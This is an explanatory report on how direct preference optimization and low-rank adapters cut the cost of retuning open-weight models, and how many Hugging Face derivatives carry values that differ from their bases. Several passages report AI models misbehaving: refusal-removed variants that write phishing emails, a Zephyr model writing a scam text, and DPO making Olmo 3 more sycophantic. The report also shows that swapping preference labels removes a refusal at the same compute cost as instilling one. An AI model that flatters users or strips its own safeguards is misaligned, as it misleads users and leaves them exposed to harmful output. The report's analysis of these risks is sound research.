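# How cheap preference fine-tuning multiplies AI models with different values

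## Open weights, fine-tuning and what counts as a model with different values

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are billions of numbers that determine what a language model writes in reply to a text. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models are open-weight. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed, so customers send text to the company's servers and get replies back without receiving the weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further (fine-tuning), usually for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. One release can lead to hundreds of published models this way, and some of them refuse, recommend or endorse different things from the original.

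A model's "values", in this context, are its stable tendencies in what it refuses, recommends, endorses and gives priority to. The word carries no claim about inner experience. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, made part of this measurable. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to each model five times over, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The value of a model θ on a topic T is the average of those ratings over all questions x and answers y:

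$$v_\theta(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[\,p(s\mid x,y,T)\,],\quad s\in\{\text{support},\text{neutral},\text{oppose}\}$$

A model might score 0.6 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 oppose on immigration. The measure captures stances but misses much else, including most of what a model will or won't help with.

### How a maker's choices get into a chat model

Most AI developers don't release their training data or the intermediate versions of their models. The Allen Institute for AI published both for its Olmo 3 family, which makes Olmo a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across up to 5.9 trillion fragments of web pages, academic papers and code. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

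In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate example answers. In preference fine-tuning, it trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and learns to favour answers like the better one. Olmo's makers do this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate model to score the answers. Reinforcement learning comes last and rewards answers that meet set criteria, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. *Olmo 3* reports that training the larger reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, which anyone who downloads the weights can skip, and everything afterwards took about 9.

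*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo recipe, reports 2.1 million example answers but only 150,000 preference pairs. Other developers order the stages differently. Apertus 1.5, another fully open model, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO and ends with a separate alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). One line of Olmo 3 skips supervised fine-tuning.

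Refusals, politics and tone can enter at any of these points. Some political slant comes from pretraining. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues that traced bias from pretraining text into tools for detecting hate speech and misinformation. But a model's stances seem to come mostly from the example answers it is trained on. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the same small Llama model on two different datasets, it became much more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, and more supportive after training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. Preference fine-tuning on standard data then changed little, because the better and the worse answer in a typical pair expressed nearly the same values. It did change the model's values when the researchers built pairs whose answers deliberately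 differed in values.

Developers can evidently give a model a trait that nobody chose. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO. Training on pairs that contrasted a large model's answers with a tiny model's produced more sycophancy than training on pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

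Models learn to refuse from example answers that decline and from pairs of answers in which the one that declines is preferred. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes refusals common to nearly all makers' models, such as those for weapon instructions or sexual material involving children, from refusals specific to one maker. These follow the maker's own policies or politics, as in DeepSeek-R1's handling of questions about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square.

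### What published weights allow

A company that serves a closed model can put filters around it, watch for misuse, and change or withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* how publishing the weights removes these controls. Users can switch off any filter outside the weights and fine-tune the model however they like, and nobody can monitor all the copies or recall them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

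The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that customers can also fine-tune some closed models through the maker's interface, but the maker can still see who they are and cut off their access. Switching off the filters around an open model does not change the behavior it learned in training. Naseh and colleagues found R1's political evasions in privately run copies that used no DeepSeek server. To avoid those evasions, a user has to change the weights or find an instruction that works around them.

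### Four kinds of derivative

People often publish modified models on the Hub, Hugging Face's public site for sharing models and the largest of its kind. Any published model made from another is a derivative, and the model it came from is its base model, even if that was already a finished chat model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader names the base model and can state whether the derivative is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantization. If the uploader doesn't state this, the Hub infers it.

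A fine-tune is the base model after further training. An adapter leaves the base weights as they are and adds a small set of new ones that change the model's behaviour. Either can change the model's values, depending on the training data. A merge combines the weights of two or more existing models, often with no new training, and can change values when those models differ. Quantization stores the same weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It isn't intended to change values, and it doesn't above a certain number of bits.

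Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, located that point for two models. He asked compressed copies of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B to continue articles that opened with a stereotype, and counted how often they challenged, corrected or declined it. Down to about 4 bits per weight (the originals use 16), this rate stayed within 5 percentage points of the original model's. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points. Much of that drop came from copies breaking down, since the most compressed Qwen copies often just repeated the prompt. The Gemma copy at 2.2 bits kept writing and endorsed the stereotype more often, by 17 points when one model judged the responses and by 5 when another did.

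These labels show how a file was made, and "fine-tune" covers a model trained to tutor maths as well as one trained to change its political answers. Publishing habits also add to the number of files. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests that makers put compressed (quantized) copies in a separate repository, the site's term for a model's page and files. The page for Perplexity's *R1 1776*, a retuned DeepSeek-R1, lists 25 derivatives, 12 of which are quantized copies.

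### From derivatives to variants

A variant is a derivative that answers value-laden questions measurably differently from its base model. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 has four derivatives: a copy compressed to 5 bits per weight, a medical fine-tune, a politically retuned version, and a refusal-removed model (one altered to stop declining what its maker trained it to decline). Suppose each gets a contested question (how would Taiwanese independence affect Nvidia's share price?) and a borderline request (write a convincing phishing email for a staff training exercise), and that the base model declines to write the email.

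According to Perplexity's release text, *r1 1776*, the base model, DeepSeek-R1, responded to the contested question by declining to discuss the share price and reciting that Taiwan "has been an integral part of China since ancient times". Perplexity's retuned version discussed chip supply, investor fear and possible Chinese retaliation, and concluded that the shares would almost certainly plummet in the short term. The other entries below are expectations based on tests of other models.

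| Derivative | Taiwan and Nvidia | Phishing email | Variant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Official Chinese position | Declines | No |
| Medical fine-tune | Official Chinese position | Unclear without a test | Perhaps |
| Politically retuned | Market analysis | Probably declines | Yes |
| Refusal-removed | Possibly still the official position | Writes it | Yes |

The refusal-removed model counts as a variant because of its answer on the email. In a pilot test, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails left on models of this type. The model's answer on Taiwan is harder to predict. Naseh and colleagues distinguish R1's outright refusals from its stock patriotic replies, and a method that suppresses refusals may well leave the stock replies unchanged.

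Fine-tuning a model on clinical questions can change what it refuses, even though developers don't intend that. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and a medical model made from it scored 4.50; for the 32-billion-parameter pair, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that another medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than its base on every safety measure and showed more demographic bias, though some of those measures test whether the model spots contradictions, which is closer to competence than to values. Medical fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe, so each model has to be tested. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical fine-tune, UltraMedical,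 was safer than its base, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

So the four derivatives make two variants, or three if the medical model turns out to differ. The count also depends on the questions, since the refusal-removed model might not count if the tester asked only about Taiwan. The difference also has to exceed chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In one of the tests, Ferrara's lightly compressed Qwen copies differed from the original in whether any answer endorsed a stereotype on 9 to 13% of prompts, about as often as resampling the original would. A compressed copy of the retuned version adds a derivative but no new set of values, even though it disagrees with DeepSeek-R1 about Taiwan. Recognizing this requires knowing the copy's lineage, the chain of models from which it descends.

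### Changing values with a written instruction

Whoever runs a model can also change its answers without further training by putting a system prompt, a standing written instruction, before every conversation. This costs almost nothing, works on both closed and open models, and does not create a new model to count.

Instructing a model to adopt a persona is also very effective at changing its answers, at least on questionnaires. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave seven leading models 12 paragraph-long political personas and 70 political statements to agree or disagree with. The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in answers on economic issues and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model accounted for under 3%. The researchers wrote the personas to cover the political spectrum, which partly explains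 the high figures, but the model's share would have been larger if some models had stuck to their own politics. An earlier audit by Sakhawat and colleagues kept the persona fixed, varied the wording of the test, and found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation. The two results are compatible because models differ in their defaults, but an instruction can override most of the difference.

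In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found much the same using dilemmas instead of questionnaires. They tested ten models on ten values, asking each model to argue for a value, to answer neutrally, and to argue against it. Support for the value fell in that order in 93 of 100 cases. However, support for some values was harder to reduce when the prompt cast them in a bad light.

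*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) points out that models don't always follow instructions and that exact behaviour is often impossible to specify in words. Training is more direct, but impractical for anyone who wants to switch personas often. Some makers use both. Anthropic, for example, rewards even-handed political answers in training and repeats the demand in Claude's system prompt. Because prompts also shape the values a model expresses, variants on the Hub are only part of the variety in values that users meet. Cheaper tuning also competes with prompting, which was already nearly free.

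### The claim that cheap tuning weakens shared norms

The worry about cheap preference fine-tuning is that lower costs will lead people to publish more derivative models, that more derivatives will mean more models with different values, and that these models will weaken the norms that models from different makers now share. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

Derivatives may multiply for reasons unrelated to the price of preference fine-tuning, such as better base models or easier tools for compressing them. If most of the new derivatives are compressed copies and narrow task models, a tenfold increase could add hardly any models with different values. Fine-tuning on ordinary preference data would also add hardly any, because the two answers being compared differ little in values.

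Whether variants weaken norms depends on how many people use them and which values changed. If nearly everyone stays with the models of a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable systems, then thousands of variants with a handful of users each change little. A version of DeepSeek-R1 that explains how to build a weapon breaks a norm that almost every maker observes. A version that discusses Taiwan freely is also a variant, but it drops a rule specific to one maker and answers more like other makers' models.

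## The Zephyr recipe and the falling cost of preference fine-tuning

The argument that cheap tuning weakens shared norms depends on a fall in price that mostly happened in 2023. That year, direct preference optimization (DPO) removed the need for reinforcement learning in preference training, and a Hugging Face team showed with Zephyr-7B that labels written by another AI could replace human ones. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 60,000 preference pairs now takes about $8 of rented chip time. Finding useful pairs, checking the result and keeping the model running cost far more.

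### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Before DPO, developers usually trained chat models on preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes three phases of this method. In the first, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. In the second, that model writes two answers to each prompt, and people mark the better one. Developers then train a separate language model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. In the third, the chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

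Developers use a reward model partly to save money, since it supplies rewards that people would otherwise have to give by hand (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). But it makes the training cumbersome. The last phase can involve four models at once: the chat model, a frozen copy of it for comparison, the reward model, and a value function, which estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will go on to earn. If each has 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, their weights alone take up 64 gigabytes of memory. The chat model also has to keep generating new answers one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, which is much slower than scoring existing text. Rafailov and colleagues call the procedure complex and often unstable, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the final result.

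OpenAI charges for reinforcement fine-tuning by the hour, but for preference fine-tuning by the number of tokens in the dataset. Its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour for reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025.

### Deriving DPO

Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. The reference model is the chat model as it stood before preference training. The reinforcement-learning phase looks for the model that maximizes

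$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model scores unreliably, or settle on one high-scoring answer and repeat it.

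This problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define a new set of probabilities by taking the reference model's and multiplying each by an amount that grows exponentially with the reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it, for that prompt, into

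$$\beta\log Z(x)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}\big)$$

The first part doesn't depend on the model being trained. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so π* is the best possible model.

Unfortunately, nobody can compute it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could conceivably write. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model:

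$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

So, apart from the unknown constant, any reward can be calculated from how much more likely the best model is to give an answer than the reference model was.

The constant disappears once people compare answers in pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, gives the probability that someone prefers answer y_w (the winner) to answer y_l (the loser) as

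$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both answers reply to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtracting one from the other removes it. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown best model gives a loss that training can minimize over a dataset D of labelled pairs:

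$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big)\big],\qquad \rho_i=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here ρ_w and ρ_l are the log-ratios of the winning and the losing answer.

For each pair, the computer calculates four probabilities (one for each answer under each model), puts them into the formula and adjusts the weights. It needs no reward model and generates no text during training.

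The derivation assumes that labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, which is only roughly true of people. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, DPO controlled the sentiment of the output better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and short dialogues. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, so DPO's later use in much larger models, such as the Olmo 3 family, is better evidence that the method works.

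### One pair, and the same pair reversed

Take the request for a phishing email from the earlier example, and suppose a tuner wants the model to decline. The preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is the email. Partway through training, the log-ratio for the refusal is +5, meaning that the model is now about 148 times as likely to write it as the reference model was. The log-ratio for the email is −5. With β at 0.1:

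$$0.1\times\big(5-(-5)\big)=1,\qquad \sigma(1)\approx 0.73,\qquad -\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$$

The model therefore gives the refusal a 73% chance of being the preferred answer, and the loss on this pair is 0.31. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero, so the chance was 50% and the loss was 0.69. A 148-fold increase in the probability of a 500-token answer, spread evenly, makes each token only about 1% more likely.

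β controls how far this goes. If it were 0.5, the same log-ratios would already give the refusal a probability above 0.99, and the loss would have almost nothing left to push on. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong choice. That weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27 in this example. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without the weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

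If the labels are swapped, so that the email wins and the refusal loses, the loss again starts at 0.69, and the first update is the exact reverse of the earlier one. The computer processes the same tokens with the same number of operations, because nothing in the formula depends on what the answers are about. Removing a refusal therefore takes as much computation as instilling one, and tilting a model left on immigration takes as much as tilting it right. One run may still work better than the other, since earlier training can make one direction easier to learn.

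### Zephyr-7B

Within months, the Hugging Face team used DPO to build *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). They started from Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and first fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The resulting model would open an answer with "I don't have personal experiences" even when someone asked how to clean a car, so the team filtered the data down to about 200,000 dialogues and fine-tuned the model again.

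The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models. GPT-4 had rated every answer on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, the team took the answer with the best average rating as the winner and picked one of the other three at random as the loser. The judgments of which answers were better therefore came from a frontier lab's model, with no human labelling. At the time, companies such as Meta were collecting human feedback for their chat models, at a cost that Tunstall and colleagues describe as often enormous.

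The experiments ran on 16 Nvidia A100 chips and typically took two to four hours each, or 32 to 64 chip-hours. An A100 rented for $1.30 an hour in July 2026, according to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), a blog post for the chip-rental company Beam. At that price, a run would cost $42 to $83.

On MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions on which GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model ten times its size trained with RLHF on a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86, and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, Zephyr won 90.6% of the time and Llama 2 Chat 92.7%. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its output, such as Zephyr. Zephyr was much weaker than the closed models at maths and coding.

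In the preference stage, one pass of DPO raised the model's MT-Bench score to 7.00, from 6.64 with supervised fine-tuning alone. Training the model to imitate the best-rated UltraFeedback answers instead lowered the score to 6.19, so the gain depended on training on the worse answers too. Applying DPO directly to the pretrained model gave only 4.76, partly because the model never learned the format of a conversation.

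Zephyr is weak evidence about values, though, because the team aimed to make a small model helpful and left safety aside. In one of their hand-picked examples, a user asked for a scam text message. The model wrote one both before and after DPO, and the later version only added a note that the message was for educational purposes.

No single recipe has replaced Zephyr's. Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 were both trained with DPO and reinforcement learning, but in opposite orders. Instead of running the supervised stage on a raw model, many tuners now start from a finished chat model. Fireworks AI trains and serves open models for customers, and its page *Fireworks Training* offers supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The company recommends reinforcement learning to customers who can tell a good result from a bad one with tests, rules or a judge model, and fewer than 100 prompts are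 often enough. It suggests DPO for tasks where a preference is easier to express than a correct answer. Values mostly fit that description, since no test can establish the right answer on abortion, for example. But a judge model with written instructions could score those answers too.

### Low-rank adapters

Zephyr's makers updated all 7 billion weights. They didn't try low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which most tuning services now use, but they expected it to work about as well. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method because training and hosting a separate full copy of a very large model for every task had become too expensive.

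Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, called matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes in a list of 4,096 numbers, a, and puts out another list of 4,096, h. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = Wa + BAa$$

At rank 16, A condenses the 4,096 inputs into 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 back into 4,096. The number of weights to train, following the formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), is the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs:

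$$16\times(4096+4096)=131{,}072\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad 4096\times4096=16{,}777{,}216$$

That is one weight in 128. The bigger saving is in memory. A standard training program stores a gradient for every weight it trains, plus a running average of that gradient and another of its square. Training all 8 billion weights of a small model this way takes roughly 96 gigabytes, including the weights themselves, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100, Nvidia's widely rented AI chip. With LoRA, only the adapter's weights need the extra storage. For GPT-3, *LoRA* reports training 10,000 times fewer weights and using a third of the memory. LoRA also lets DPO run without a second copy of the model in memory, because switching the adapter off turns the model back into the reference model.

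Adapters also make it cheap to host many versions of one model. Suppose a hundred customers have each trained an adapter for the same 8-billion-parameter base. The server keeps one copy of the base weights in memory. When requests from different customers arrive together, it computes Wa for all of them in one batch, then adds each customer's BAa. An adapter 1/128 the size of the base takes about 125 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the full model. An H100 holding the base, with 32 gigabytes set aside for working memory, would have room for about 250 such adapters. Huynh describes this as the economic basis of Tinker, the tuning service of the AI company Thinking Machines, which trains every customer's adapter on a shared copy of the base. The hundredth set of values adds very little to the hosting bill, and because none of these adapters has to appear on the Hub, a count of public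 models can miss them all.

Customers can usually take their adapter elsewhere. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) shows researchers how to train an adapter on Together AI, another managed service, then copy the file to the university's machines and run it there. The adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, though its owner can merge the two into a single ordinary model.

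Companies disagree about how much an adapter can change. Huynh cites Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, who found that adapters match full fine-tuning if they cover all the model's layers and the dataset doesn't contain more information than they can store. Fireworks AI maintains that full training can change behaviour in ways that adapters can't. Each company's view suits what it sells, since Thinking Machines' Tinker offers only adapters and Fireworks offers both. But a few thousand preference pairs make a small dataset, so Thinking Machines is probably closer to the truth when it comes to changing values. Full training of a very large model is also expensive. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, Fireworks uses 64 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost $832 an hour at its list price.

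### The price of a small run

Take 60,000 pairs, slightly fewer than UltraFeedback yields, with two answers of 500 tokens each. That makes 60 million tokens. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and another four to work out how the weights should change. The reference model has to process the token as well, for two more. With 8 billion parameters:

$$6\times10^{7}\ \text{tokens}\times 8\times10^{9}\ \text{parameters}\times 8\approx 3.8\times10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

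An H100 can in theory perform about 990 trillion such operations a second. At 40% of that rate, which is reasonable in practice, the run takes 2 hours and 42 minutes. Pretraining a model of this size on Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 74,000 times as many operations. European guidance treats a tuner as the provider of a new model once the tuning uses a certain share of the original training computation, and this run uses far less than that.

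EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, which makes the run cost $8. At the $8 an hour that Fireworks AI charges for the same chip, it would cost $22. Going through the data three times, as Zephyr's makers did, roughly triples either figure, and long prompts add to it. Training an adapter lowers the cost, because the computer can skip about a quarter of the operations when the base weights stay fixed. A calculation from Huynh's figures for training speed gives a cost in the same range. An older A100 processes 14 million tokens an hour when training an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model, so one supervised pass over 60 million tokens would cost under $6.

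The average rent of an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, when Zephyr was released, to $2.80 in November 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The same run would have cost $18 in late 2023. Rents then stopped falling, and one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Tinker raised its training prices in July by about 10% for most models and by 42% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus, but the H100's price was still rising slightly that week in EconoTimes' figures.

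A saving of $10 has probably not persuaded many people to train and publish a model. If cheap preference tuning did drive the growth in derivatives, the more likely causes are the simpler method and the free AI-labelled data of 2023, and tools that spare people from writing training code.

### Managed services and very large models

Many people who fine-tune models upload their data to a service and pay by the token instead of renting chips. The table shows the cost of training on the same 60 million tokens at late-2026 prices from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* and from Fireworks AI.

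| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Service | Price per million tokens | 60 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion (all) | Tinker | $0.44 | $26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion (5 billion) | Tinker | $0.74 | $44 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion (12 billion) | Fireworks | $2.32 | $139 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (all) | Either | $4.10 | $246 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion (17 billion) | Tinker | $6.60 | $396 |
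| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion (40 billion) | Either | $14.58 | $875 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Tinker | $32.00 | $1,920 |

Size alone is a poor guide to these prices. Most large open models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and Thinking Machines charges based on the weights used. So tuning gpt-oss-120b costs less than a fifth as much as tuning a Qwen model a quarter its size.

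DPO can cost up to twice what the table shows, because Thinking Machines charges the full training rate even when a training program only computes an answer's probability, as it must for the reference model. But few tuners need 60,000 pairs, and Fireworks AI recommends hundreds to thousands. With 2,000 pairs of the same length, training costs 88 cents for Qwen3-8B and $64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, excluding the cost of the reference model. Together AI's *Pricing* lists a minimum charge of $4 on most jobs, which is more than the Qwen3-8B run would cost. Fireworks AI is offering free DPO on Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, until 7 December 2026, with no credit card required.

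The more important change over the past year is among the largest models, at the bottom of the table. In December 2025, Tinker opened to everyone and added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Someone with a few hundred dollars and no hardware can now retune some of the most capable open models. This is possible mainly because of adapters, mixtures of experts, and companies that run the large clusters these models need and divide the cost among their customers; chip rental prices contributed little.

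### What stays expensive

Public preference datasets are free, but most are designed to make models helpful and, as Bhatia and colleagues found, hardly change a model's stances. Someone who wants a model with different values often has to make new preference pairs. If a person earning $30 an hour spends five minutes on each of 2,000 pairs, the data costs $5,000, while renting an H100 to train on it costs about 27 cents.

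An AI can write the pairs for much less. At Fireworks AI's prices, the 2 million tokens of answers would cost $1.20 from gpt-oss-120b, or $30 from the larger Kimi K3. This weakens the claim that data is a barrier, at least for someone content with rough results. But generated answers contain the habits of the model that wrote them, as Zephyr's makers discovered with the car-cleaning question, and a person has to read the answers to spot those habits.

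The same is true of evaluation. A falling loss shows only that the model ranks its training pairs correctly. Zephyr did so almost perfectly after one pass through the data, well before its benchmark scores peaked. A tuner also needs to know whether the model's new stance holds up when questions are reworded, and whether the model has started refusing more, flattering users or getting facts wrong. Ready-made benchmarks such as MT-Bench don't cover this, and Bhatia and colleagues needed 550 questions just to measure stances. The training run in the budget above takes less than an afternoon, while Fireworks AI's service, in which its researchers help a customer prepare data, design tests and train a model, takes six to ten weeks.

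Keeping the model running on a single H100 costs $71 a day at the November price, almost nine times as much as the training run, and over $2,100 a month. Fireworks AI by default shuts down a customer's dedicated chips after an idle hour, which saves money for those with few users. Publishing the weights on the Hub passes the cost to whoever downloads them. That cost is low for small models, since an 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per weight takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. GLM-5.3 compressed to the same degree needs five H100s just to hold its weights, which costs about $350 a day. A retuned version of a model that size may reach almost nobody unless a company hosts it, even if it is cheap to make.

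Finally, tuners have to repeat the work for each new base model. An adapter trained for one model is useless on the next, and base models are replaced quickly. In June 2026, half a year after Tinker opened to everyone, Thinking Machines retired all the models it had launched with, including the Llama 3 family and two large Qwen models. A tuner can reuse the preference pairs, but Rafailov and colleagues recommend pairs drawn from the model being trained, because it may never write the answers another model would. When that isn't possible, they first fine-tune the new model on the preferred answers, so that its own answers are closer to those in the pairs. The tuner also has to repeat the tests, since each new base model has its own refusals and stances. A tuner who stays with an old base model still has a working model, because nobody can recall the weights, but it falls further behind with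 every release.

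## What the derivative counts on Hugging Face measure

Each time a tuner repeats this work for a new base model and publishes the result, the Hub gains a repository, and the old one usually stays up. On 28 October 2026, the counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page stood at 3,192,960. Most of these repositories don't hold a distinct AI model with its own habits. Many hold the same model in another file format, most have hardly ever been downloaded, and some of the most popular hold models that can't answer questions.

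### The count since January

Hugging Face's summer report listed 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million at the end of July, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That is about 2,500 new models a day. The October counter implies about 2,600 a day since the end of July, so the Hub's growth has barely sped up.

The best-documented family is Alibaba's Qwen. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in its spring report (Hugging Face, 2026) and 151,448 in its summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, a technology research firm. The autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), came out on 30 November and gave a figure of more than 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

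| Date in 2026 | Public models | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 2.43 million | |
| 17 March (spring report) | Over 2 million | Over 113,000 |
| 14 August (summer report) | 2.96 million | 151,448 |
| 28 October (site counter) | 3.19 million | |
| 30 November (autumn report) | Over 3 million | Over 170,000 |

These are publication dates, and the counts can be older. The summer report says Qwen derivatives grew by 180 to 210 a day all year, which is 7 or 8% of all new models. But going from 113,000 in mid-March to 151,448 at the end of July would require about 280 a day. At the reported rate, Qwen would have passed 113,000 derivatives in January, so the spring report's count probably dates from around then.

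"Public models" covers every kind of machine-learning model, including speech recognisers, image generators and programs that sort photographs. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the largest study of how models on the Hub descend from one another, found that FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most direct descendants. Many of these are probably adapters for a particular visual style. Such adapters are cheap to train and numerous, but they don't express views on political questions such as immigration.

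### Why Alibaba counts twice as many

In August, within a day of the summer report, Alibaba said Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, twice Hugging Face's figure. It gave the number in an emailed statement and did not define "derivative", as Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

Part of the gap probably comes from how people label their models. The narrower count includes only models whose uploaders named a Qwen model as the base. The spring report also counts every model with a Qwen tag. This wider count already exceeded 200,000 when the narrower one stood at 113,000. A model can get a Qwen tag because its configuration file uses Qwen's architecture, even if the uploader never named a base model. If the wider count grew in proportion to the narrower one, it would have reached about 268,000 by August.

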